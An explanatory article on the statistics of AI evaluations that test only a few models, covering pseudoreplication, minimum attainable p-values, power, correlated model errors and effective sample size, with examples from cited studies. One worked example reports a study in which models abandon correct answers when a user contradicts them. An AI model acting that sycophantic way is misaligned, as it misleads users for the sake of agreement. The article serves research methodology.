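# Reporting results from AI evaluations that cover only a few models

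## What is the sample when an evaluation covers only a few models?

An AI evaluation tests one or more AI systems on the same set of questions or tasks. The evaluator scores the responses and reports a figure, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. AI companies publish these figures when they release a model. Government institutes and academic researchers also run evaluations, often to compare models from several companies.

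Many evaluations test a small number of models on a large number of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, lists 84 benchmarks (standard question sets that many evaluators reuse), with their sizes where known. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492 questions and results for 7 models. CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks and 8 models, and IgakuQA, which draws on Japanese medical licensing exams, has 1,471 questions and 5 models. Some benchmarks cover far more models, such as LiveBench with 195. But the model sample, the set of models an evaluation compares, often contains between three and twelve.

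Evaluators need a sample size to test how certain a result is. A table of eight models can summarize thousands of answers, and whether the sample is eight, several thousand, or something in between depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

### The grid behind a score

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the output of every evaluation as a table with one row per model and one column per item, where an item is a single question or task. Runs and specifications add two more dimensions. A run is one pass of a model through the items, and further runs with identical settings are repeats. Repeats matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices: the wording of the prompt, the person or program that judges the answers, the scoring rule, and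 the treatment of answers that yield no usable score. A different specification produces a different set of scores, sometimes from the same answers.

Suppose that 8 models each answer 200 items three times under one specification. The evaluator then has 8 × 200 × 3 = 4,800 answers, which come from 8 models, 200 items, and 1,600 pairs of a model and an item. The number of answers is almost never the right sample size, though it is the most tempting choice, because one model's three answers to the same item tend to be very similar.

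*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, shows how much the choice of what to count as an observation can matter. It has 225 short scenarios, and the evaluators ran each one 30 times per model at a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word. The 30 answers were therefore nearly identical. Counting all 6,750 runs as separate observations would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30. The evaluators instead counted 225 observations and reported the repeats separately, as a rate of agreement.

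Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) lists it among the common failures of studies that use language models. Lin advises researchers to decide what counts as one observation (the unit of analysis) when they design the study.

### Four statistical terms

Take a single model that answers 200 items and gets 160 of them right, a score of 80%.

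A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard method. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Here the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

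A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose the evaluator rewords the prompt and runs the model again. Ten answers change, nine from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. If the rewording made no difference, each change was equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the rewording made no difference.

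An *effect size* is the magnitude of a difference. The new wording gained a net eight items out of 200, so its effect size is 4 percentage points. A p-value cannot replace the effect size, because with enough items even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point will be statistically significant.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If a developer has promised 80% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 85%, the difference will be statistically significant in only about 41% of tests with 200 items, but in about 82% of tests with 500 items. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (Williams and Bornmann, 2014), a guide for researchers who study citations, uses 80% as its example of a power target.

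All these quantities refer to an imaginary repetition of the study. In the examples above, the repetition would test the same model on new items or in new runs. *Beyond p values* (2016) points out that p-values and confidence intervals describe how safely one can extrapolate from a sample to a population, so when the sample is already the population, they seem at first to have nothing left to describe. The evaluator therefore has to specify what a repetition would sample anew before computing anything.

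### Three claims and the sample each needs

An evaluator who tests 8 models on 200 items could be making a claim about these models on these items, about these models on similar items, or about models in general. Sentences making these claims can look almost alike. "Model A beat Model B on this benchmark" is about the tested items only. "Model A is better than Model B at chemistry" also covers chemistry questions outside the benchmark. "Models do worse at chemistry than at biology" extends the claim to untested models.

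| Claim | What a repetition would draw afresh | Sample in the example |
|---|---|---|
| These models on these items | Runs | 3 runs of each item |
| These models on similar items | Items, and runs | 200 items |
| Models in general | Models, and perhaps items and runs | 8 models |

*New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes between the upper two rows. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST applied both measures to results from 22 language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

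An example from Miller allows a rough calculation of the gap. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to one item is 1/6. With 200 items and three runs, the standard error for the tested items alone is √((1/6)/600), or 1.7 percentage points. If the result is generalized to similar items, the standard error is √((1/12 + 1/18)/200), or 2.6 points. More runs would bring the first figure towards zero, but the second would stay above 2.0 points because the number of items would still be 200.

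Generalizing from the tested models to models in general adds uncertainty that more repeats or more items cannot reduce. If true scores vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 8 independently drawn models has a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, even when the evaluator knows each model's true score exactly.

### Are the models a sample at all?

The last calculation assumed that the eight models were drawn from a larger population, an assumption many researchers reject. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as draws from a larger set but treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose judge models (those that score other models' answers) "with intent" and do not seek to generalise to a population of models. Similarly, a hospital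 choosing among eight products is interested only in those eight and does not need to infer anything about other models.

On this view, there is no reason to run an across-model test, which is a significance test that counts each model as one observation. Uncertainty about items and runs remains, so a within-model test, which uses the items as observations, is still useful.

Social scientists have debated the same problem for decades in terms of "apparent populations", datasets that contain every existing case, such as all US states. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) takes the strict position that such data have no sampling error and statistical inference is unnecessary. Researchers often reply by positing a "super-population", an imaginary larger group from which the observed cases came. The paper calls this circular because the super-population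 is defined only as whatever group the data would have come from if they were a random sample.

Williams and Bornmann defend significance tests on complete data with two arguments. First, they cite Deming and Stephan, who wrote in 1941 that any recommendation for action involves a prediction, and that even a census is only a sample for this purpose. Second, they compare the observed cases to a hundred tosses of a coin, which are not all the tosses there could be. The cases are likewise one outcome of a process that might have turned out differently. Williams and Bornmann also report opposing views, including Schneider's complaint that super-populations are "very often assumed, but seldom justified".

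The coin-toss argument is almost literally true for runs, since the evaluator can repeat them. It is reasonable for items, because somebody could write more questions of the same sort, but weak for models. Training does involve randomness, and a developer could have ended up with a slightly different model, but nobody can describe the process that generates "the next eight models" the way they can describe a coin toss. The argument about the future is stronger, since people who read safety evaluations usually do care about the next release. But that release will differ systematically from the tested models because it will use newer training methods and more computing power, so even a perfect random sample of this year's models would not represent next year's.

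Suppose an evaluator tests four open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters, and four closed models. The open-weight models comply with 30% of harmful requests and the closed ones with 18%. If the evaluator regards these eight models as the whole group, they can report that the four open-weight models complied 12 percentage points more often, with an interval that reflects the items and runs. The claim "open-weight models are less safe" also covers untested models, including some that do not exist yet. An evaluator who makes this claim is treating the eight models as a sample, and should describe the population and how the eight were selected from it. Any p-value for the claim must then be based on eight observations rather than thousands of answers, which limits how small it can be.

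There is also a causal argument for statistical inference on complete data. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that uncertainty remains even when researchers observe everyone in the population, because they see each person's outcome with the treatment or without it, never both. But an AI model, unlike a patient, can answer the same item under two prompts with no memory of the first attempt, so the evaluator sees both outcomes, apart from noise between runs. Random assignment also cannot justify a p-value for the gap between open-weight and closed models, because developers do not choose at random which models' weights to release.

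Some researchers analyse their results twice, treating the models first as a fixed set and then as a sample from a broader population. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with six models. Its main effect, of conversation memory on one kind of hallucination, stayed clearly different from zero in the second analysis. The paper notes that six models give a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary. The second analysis is a useful check, but the six models were still hand-picked, not drawn at random.

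Intervals built to allow for new judge models are wider than necessary for a reader interested only in the fixed panel. Messing reports that they cover the true value for that panel 99 to 100% of the time, when the aim was 95%.

### Why models are rarely independent draws

Treating the models as a sample raises another problem, because the usual formulas assume that each observation is drawn independently, and many AI models are related. One company may release several models that differ mainly in size. Different companies may adapt the same base model, a general-purpose model that others train further for their own uses. Developers train on much of the same public text. Some also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so the new model picks up some of the existing model's behavior.

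Evaluators tend to pick models that are famous or that they can access cheaply, so the selection is not random either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, a single service that forwards requests to many providers. This is a sensible way to assemble a large panel, but it makes models that no such service offers less likely to be included. *GYROval* states that its panel of 20 models is not a random sample.

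In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made one of the largest measurements of how alike models are in practice. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with the one time in three expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

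Shared origins explain part of this. Among models on HuggingFace, having the same developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with about 8, other things equal. But more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Picking one model per company therefore does not guarantee independence.

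Even unrelated models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are attractive. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou ran 38 models five times on each of ten benchmarks and, for each of the 703 pairs, used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a given question would coincide anyway. They then rescaled the excess so that 0 means no more agreement than estimated and 1 means the maximum possible. When they grouped pairs by how similar the models' ordinary writing is in meaning, the average excess was about 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs. When they grouped pairs by a measure of difference based on text compression, it fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

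So the excess is much smaller than the raw agreement suggests, though still above zero for the most distant group. Tieman and Markou's correction also removes the effect of any misconception that all current models share. This is right for inference about current models but too generous for inference about later ones, which might not share the misconception. Because the 703 pairs come from only 38 models, they computed their intervals by resampling models rather than pairs, 2,000 times.

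Studies with smaller panels also find that models make similar errors, though their baselines are less careful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three developers, on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd. Part of any such correlation arises because all forecasters face the same surprising outcomes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

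Similarity between models can also make comparisons between them more precise. When two models score poorly on the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item, which cancels out the shared difficulty. Under Miller's formula for such paired comparisons, if both models' scores vary equally from item to item, a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores halves the variance of their difference, compared with treating the scores as unrelated.

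For claims about models in general, though, similarity between models reduces the effective sample size. If the overall scores of n models have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With eight models and a ρ of 0.3, that is about 2.6 independent models. The agreement rates above cannot be used as ρ because they describe answers to single items, not how whole-model scores vary around a population average. Eight models are also far too few to estimate ρ directly. Counting lineages is cruder but feasible. If five of the eight models descend from two base models, the panel contains at most five separate lineages.

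## What can a significance test across a few models show?

Suppose an evaluator treats four open-weight and four closed models as a sample of models in general. A test across models then has only eight observations, no matter how many items each model answered. That is enough to run a test, but most real effects will not reach significance, and those that do will tend to look larger than they are. The evaluator can calculate how serious these problems are before running any models.

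### The smallest p-value a test can give

Suppose each of four open-weight models complied with more harmful requests than any of four closed ones. In an exact permutation test, the evaluator lists every way of assigning four "open" and four "closed" labels to the eight models, then calculates the share of labellings that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 labellings. Only two produce a gap that large in either direction, because the models labelled "open" must be either the four highest scorers or the four lowest. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which is the smallest this test can give with four models in each group. With three in each group there are only 20 labellings, so the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, and the result cannot be significant at 0.05. With five in each group the minimum is 2/252, or 0.008.

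The sign test suits a different design, in which the evaluator runs every model under two conditions, such as two prompts, and counts how many scores go up. If the condition made no difference, each model would be equally likely to go up or down, and the probability that all n models move the same way would be 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five models and 0.031 for six.

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same models agree, such as rankings by size and by compliance rate. There are n! possible orders of n models. One matches the first ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/n!, which is 0.083 with four models and 0.017 with five.

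| Models | Two groups, split as evenly as possible | Sign test | Rank correlation | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.00005 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.002 | below 0.00001 | 0.63 |

The p-values in the three middle columns are best cases, because they assume a perfect result. If one closed model outscores one open-weight model, a rank-based test of four against four gives 0.057 instead of 0.029. If seven of eight models go up and one goes down, the sign test gives 0.070. With five models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.083. In all these designs, a single exception is enough to lose significance. Uneven groups raise the minimum p-value, which is 2/28, or 0.071, for two models against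 six.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared groups of this size. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Scaffolding here means the extra turns, such as feedback and requests to reconsider, that surround a model when it works as an agent. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was real or fake. In one condition they answered once, and in another the user then contradicted the answer, whatever it was, and asked the model to reconsider.

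Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Under pressure, they abandoned a correct answer in an average of 17.3% of trials, compared with 21.5% for the other three. Jittham found no significant difference using a test that treats each answer as an observation. If each model is treated as an observation instead, 10 of the 20 possible ways to divide the six models into two groups of three produce a gap at least as large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.50. Even if the two groups' rates had not overlapped at all, the p-value would only have fallen to 0.10.

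These minimums apply to exact tests, which rely on counting alone, and a t-test can give a lower p-value. All six of Jittham's models lost accuracy under pressure, by between 3.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the sign test gives its minimum of 0.031. A paired t-test on the same losses gives about 0.0003, with a 95% interval for the average loss of 4.5 to 8.0 points. Its p-value is lower partly because it uses the sizes of the losses, which the sign test ignores, and partly because it assumes that such losses follow a bell curve across models, which can't be checked with only six. Still, six models can be enough to establish an average effect that is large and varies little from model to model.

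### Correlations across models

Evaluators often want to know whether a model's score can be predicted from its size, its general ability or its score on another test. They usually answer with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. The standard test converts r to t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), where n is the number of models. With eight models, t must exceed 2.447 in either direction to be significant at the 0.05 level, which corresponds to an r of 0.71. The threshold for r is 0.88 with five models and 0.63 with ten (see the last column of the table). Many correlations that researchers would consider strong are not significant with this few models.

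A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. The usual method, developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher, transforms the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 with eight models, z is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.009 to 1.744. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about −0.01 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

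Jittham's study contains an even weaker correlation. One of its models, GPT-4.1, called 92.5% of the reviews truthful before the user applied any pressure. Jittham suspected that models like this looked more resistant to pressure than they were, because they had little room to move further towards "truthful". If so, models that called more reviews truthful at the start should have abandoned fewer correct answers. Across the six models, the correlation between the two was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

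Jittham calls this result inconclusive, "not evidence against the ceiling effect", and gives an interval of about −0.85 to 0.70. Recomputing it with Fisher's method from the six pairs of scores gives −0.86 to 0.75. Both intervals cover most of the possible range, so "inconclusive" is right. The negative sign is also weak evidence, because removing GPT-4.1 changes the correlation to +0.54 across the other five models.

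Jittham estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models, but recommends that future studies use at least 15 to 20. By the same calculation, a study with 15 models would detect that correlation about half the time, and a study with 20 would detect it less than two-thirds of the time.

Confidence intervals narrow slowly as more models are added. *MLAIRE* (2026), an evaluation of multilingual search systems, compared 33 retrieval models and found a correlation of −0.40 between two of its measures on one dataset. The interval was −0.65 to −0.07, which indicates a negative correlation but leaves open whether it is strong or very weak.

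### Low power and exaggerated effects

If the true correlation between model size and compliance is 0.4, an evaluator who tests eight models will get a significant result only about 16% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator will report "no significant correlation", which careless readers may take as evidence of no correlation.

Significant results are misleading in a different way, because they can overstate the correlation. With eight models, no correlation below 0.71 counts as significant. So if the true correlation is 0.4, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 0.71/0.4, or about 1.8. If evaluators mainly write up significant results, readers will mostly see overestimates.

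Significant estimates are less reliable when the true effect is weaker. If the true correlation is 0.1, a significant estimate is at least seven times too large, and about a quarter of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

Comparisons between two groups have the same problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculates the power of a common rank-based test. Its observations are repeated queries, but the arithmetic would be the same for independent models. With five observations per group, the test has a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large effect. Reaching 80% takes 15 to 25 observations. So a comparison of five models with five others can give a p-value as low as 0.008, but it is unlikely to give a significant result even when the difference is large.

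By contrast, *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) used panels of 27 and 44 models. STAMP is also the name of the paper's score for image classifiers, which measures how consistently a classifier responds to related images, such as successive X-rays of the same patient. The paper tests whether this score predicts how well the classifier will perform on images from a new source, such as another hospital. It also simulates the power of a rank correlation test for several true correlations. The row for eight models below is a rough calculation for an ordinary correlation, added here for comparison.

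| Models | True correlation 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (rough) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 44 | 0.865 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

With 27 models, a study will rarely miss a correlation of 0.7. With eight, it will miss one about half the time.

The table is more useful than the conclusion Mahbub and Biswas draw from it. They look up the correlations they observed, which were 0.905 or higher for the 27 models, and report power above 0.998. This treats the observed correlations as the true ones. Power calculated this way adds little to the p-value, because a strong observed correlation always produces a high figure. An evaluator should instead look up the weakest correlation that would matter in practice. If that is 0.5, 27 models give a power of 0.68, below the usual target of 0.80.

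The significance threshold sets how often a test finds an effect where none exists, at 5% here. Power does not change that rate, though Mahbub and Biswas also say that high power rules out "under-powered false positives". Large panels can still exaggerate a weak effect. On one X-ray dataset, Mahbub and Biswas's 44 models gave a correlation of 0.311 (p = 0.044). With 44 models, a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be significant, so this estimate barely qualified and may well be too high.

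### What unanimity proves

Small panels are better suited to a simpler claim, that most models show an effect. Suppose an evaluator draws eight models at random from some population, and all eight show the effect. If a share q of the population shows it, the chance of this result is q⁸, which is 5% when q is 0.69 and smaller for any lower q. The one-sided 95% lower bound on q is therefore 0.69.

If all eight tested models show the effect, the lower bound on the share of models that have it is 69%, which is well above half but much less than "all models". If one of the eight is an exception, the bound falls to 53%. The bound is 55% for five out of five, 61% for six out of six and 74% for ten out of ten. To show that at least 90% of models have the effect, the evaluator would need 29 out of 29.

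The bound concerns how common the effect is, not how large it is. It also assumes that each model's result is real rather than due to chance in the items or runs. In Jittham's study, the share of reviews called truthful rose under pressure in all six models, by 4 to 15 points. (The six increases average 11.2 points, although the paper gives 12.8 as the mean.) If all six increases count, the bound is 61%. But the 4-point increase, for GPT-4.1, was not statistically significant on its own. If only the five clear increases count, the result is five out of six and the bound is 42%.

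Random sampling is the harder assumption to defend. Jittham picked two models from each of three companies, so the six models are not a random sample or fully independent. All six are also older than the current frontier models.

Results can also be unanimous across items, and this kind of unanimity is easy to overrate. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 language models the same 80 creative tasks and scored each response for imagination and unsupported invention. For each of the 55 tasks with enough variation in scores, they calculated the correlation between the two scores across the models. All 55 correlations were negative, and a sign test gave a p-value of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

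That number is 2/2⁵⁵, the smallest the test can give with 55 observations. It would be a fair measure of the evidence if the 55 correlations were independent, but they all come from the same 79 models. If some models are better than others at everything, they will tend to score higher on imagination and lower on invention across tasks, so all 55 correlations will tend to have the same sign.

Tang and colleagues recognise part of the problem, writing that a correlation across 79 models "is a single measurement". They looked at individual tasks to check that the correlation did not arise from averaging. The 55 results are good evidence that it didn't, but much weaker evidence about why the correlation exists. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for a rough measure of general ability, the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.09, though they caution that this measure partly reflects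 imagination.

### Should evaluators drop p-values here?

An evaluator might therefore reasonably stop calculating across-model p-values. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, came close to doing so. They trained nine models to translate Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan's Orchid Island. They tested whether confining part of the training to neurons that seem specific to a language works better than ordinary training or training an equally small random set of neurons.

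With nine models, the smallest p-value Hsieh and Lian's exact test could give was 2/2⁹, or 0.0039. They planned sixteen comparisons, and the standard correction for that many tests raised the minimum to 0.0625, so no result could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. They acknowledge this and decline to base decisions on these p-values.

They report the average difference for each comparison, an interval around it, and the number of models that agree on its direction. Ordinary training beat targeted training in all five comparisons, by an average of 2.7 to 4.5 points on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. Eight or nine of the nine models showed this advantage in each comparison. Targeted and random neurons differed by at most 0.3 points on average, and only three to seven models shared the direction of the average. Readers learn far more from these figures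 than from a list of sixteen p-values, none below 0.0625.

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) likewise interprets its correlations, each based on 9 to 13 datasets, as "descriptive associations" rather than definitive evidence of general or causal effects.

The case for dropping p-values is strongest against reports that say only "significant" or "not significant". It is weaker when an interval would replace the p-value, because intervals from a few models also have limits, and these are harder to spot. Hsieh and Lian used a percentile bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws nine differences at random from the observed nine, with replacement, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages. If all the observed differences have the same sign, so does every average, and the interval must exclude zero. This would happen even with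 three models, although three differences would all have the same sign one time in four if coin tosses decided their signs.

Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow in small samples. In the comparison that targeted Yami-specific neurons, the average difference was −3.75 points and the bootstrap interval ran from −4.65 to −2.90. A t-based interval from the same average and spread runs from about −4.84 to −2.66, a quarter wider. Hsieh and Lian call their bootstrap interval a "stability interval", which sensibly avoids claiming 95% confidence.

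Evaluators can make the limit clear by reporting the smallest attainable p-value next to the exact one. In a separate set of four tests, where the corrected minimum was 0.0156, Hsieh and Lian did keep their p-values. Both comparisons with ordinary training reached that minimum, while both comparisons with random neurons gave 0.945. The comparisons with random neurons could have produced a significant result but did not. A reader could not have inferred this from the p-value of a test that was unable to reach significance.

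Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that across 28 models, the more capable ones made worse forecasts of quantities that grow explosively and may then crash, such as epidemics. To see whether the pattern also held within one company, they ranked five Anthropic models and found a correlation of −0.82 between capability and forecast quality, with an exact p-value of 0.13.

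Merrill and colleagues describe a p-value of 0.13 as the natural floor for five models, but their own formula, 2/n!, gives 0.017. Two of the five models have the same capability score, which raises the floor to 4/120, or 0.033. A perfect ordering would still have been significant, but the ordering of these five models was not perfect. The correlation points the same way as in the larger panel, so it is weak support for the pattern.

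The smallest attainable p-value also helps readers judge very small reported values. Mahbub and Biswas compared STAMP scores for 31 conventionally trained classifiers and 5 that had mostly learned from unlabelled images, and reported p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. There are 376,992 ways to choose 5 models from 36, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/376,992, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The reported value therefore shows only that the two groups' scores did not overlap, and the closest scores were just 0.0005 apart (0.7540 and 0.7535). Elsewhere the paper gives permutation p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but its stated method uses 10,000 random shuffles, which cannot support a value much below 1 in 10,000. Those figures presumably come from a formula.

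A report can state the smallest possible p-value in a few words. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026), which compares text-compression algorithms on ten sets of strings, does this in the running text: p = 0.0039 = 2/2⁹, the minimum for nine untied pairs. An AI evaluation could similarly report "p = 0.057; smallest possible with four models against four, 0.029". When the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, as with three models against three, the evaluator can leave the p-value out and print the six scores.

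## Can many answers per model make up for having few models?

Suppose four open-weight and four closed models each answer the same 400 harmful requests. The open-weight models comply with 30% on average and the closed ones with 18%. Pooling the answers gives 1,600 per group, and the standard test for a difference between two percentages then gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. If the rates in each group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a t-test comparing the four open-weight rates with the four closed ones gives a p-value of about 0.14.

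400 answers from one model mainly measure how cautious that model is, but the pooled test treats each answer as independent evidence about open-weight or closed models in general. The pooled figure is less misleading for a claim about only these eight models, but it is still wrong because all eight answered the same 400 requests.

### What a pooled answer is worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two answers from the same model. It equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models. If k models give m answers each, the average of all the answers is only as precise as the average of

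km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. This effective sample size has the same form as the one for similar models in the first section. The denominator, which survey statisticians call the design effect, grows with m because each answer overlaps with the m − 1 others from its model.

With 6 models, 400 answers per model and a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,400/20.95, or about 115 independent answers. As m, the number of answers per model, grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ, which here is 6/0.05 = 120.

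| Models | Answers per model | Total answers | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 81 |
| 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 115 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 119 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 163 |

Collecting 40 answers from each of twelve models gives more information about models in general than collecting 4,000 from each of six, and it takes a fiftieth as many answers in total.

Even a ρ of 0.05 matters. If the average compliance rate is 30%, it means that the models' true rates have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 10 points. Pooling gives the average rate a standard error of 0.9 points, but the correct figure is 4.3. An effective sample size of 115 still overstates the precision, because the evaluator has to estimate the spread between models from only six of them. The 95% interval should therefore extend 2.57 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, which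 makes it ±11 points, compared with ±1.8 from pooling.

*AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages sway the judgments of language models, reports a ρ of 0.026 across 12 models from 5 providers. That limits the effective sample size to about 460 answers. Answers to the same item are also correlated, since some items are harder than others for every model. In this study, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variation. With hundreds of items, this matters little for the average across models. Including it in the example of 6 models and 400 items lowers the effective sample size from 115 to 113.

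At the other extreme, when ρ is 1, further answers about the same model add no information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed. The effective sample size was therefore 24 (72/3), and Liu and Yang give a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. With 72 independent runs, the interval would have been about 88% to 99%.

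The formula works best when it matches how the evaluator drew the sample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on groups of related questions. In GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template, variants of one template had a ρ of 0.74. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In held-out data, the spread grew by a factor of 3.52. The textbook formula predicted 2.77, and a version that allowed for the limited supply of templates predicted 3.49.

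### Comparing two conditions across models

Often the evaluator runs every model under two conditions, such as two prompts, and wants the average change. Differences in the models' overall scores then cancel out. A model that complies with 45% of requests and one that complies with 10% may both rise by 5 points. What matters is how much the *change* differs from model to model. If those changes have a standard deviation of τ, and v is the variance of the change on a single item, the standard error of the average change is roughly

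√(τ²/k + v/(km)).

Suppose six models answer 400 items under each prompt, about 15% of answers change, and the average change is 5 points. If the true changes differ little between models, with a τ of 1 point, the standard error is 0.9 points and the result is clear. If τ is 6 points, the standard error is 2.6 points, and a 5-point change is not significant with six models. More items can reduce the error that comes from the choice of items, but not the error that comes from differences between models. Jittham's six models showed a clear average loss because they reacted similarly.

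A regression can hide this problem. The main analysis in *AMEL* allows each model its own overall level but assumes that the earlier messages have the same effect on every model. One such shared effect has a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵, which depends on that assumption. The paper also reports a version with standard errors clustered by model, which drops the assumption but has only 12 clusters.

### What many answers do support

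For claims about a named model, the sample is the set of benchmark items, which can be large. Miller's item-level standard error is the starting point for estimating uncertainty. Its main weakness is that it assumes items are independent, although many benchmarks include several questions about one text or one question translated into many languages.

For questions that come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which also include the products of the deviations from the mean score for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for the Anthropic model tested. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has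 exam questions.

To compare two models, the evaluator should subtract their scores item by item and then compute the standard error of the differences. Suppose Model A answers 320 of 400 items correctly and Model B answers 300, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error is 2.9 points and the difference is not significant. But suppose both models were right on 280 items and both wrong on 60, so that only A was right on 40 and only B on 20. The paired standard error is then 1.9 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. The evaluator can report with some confidence that A beats B on items like these.

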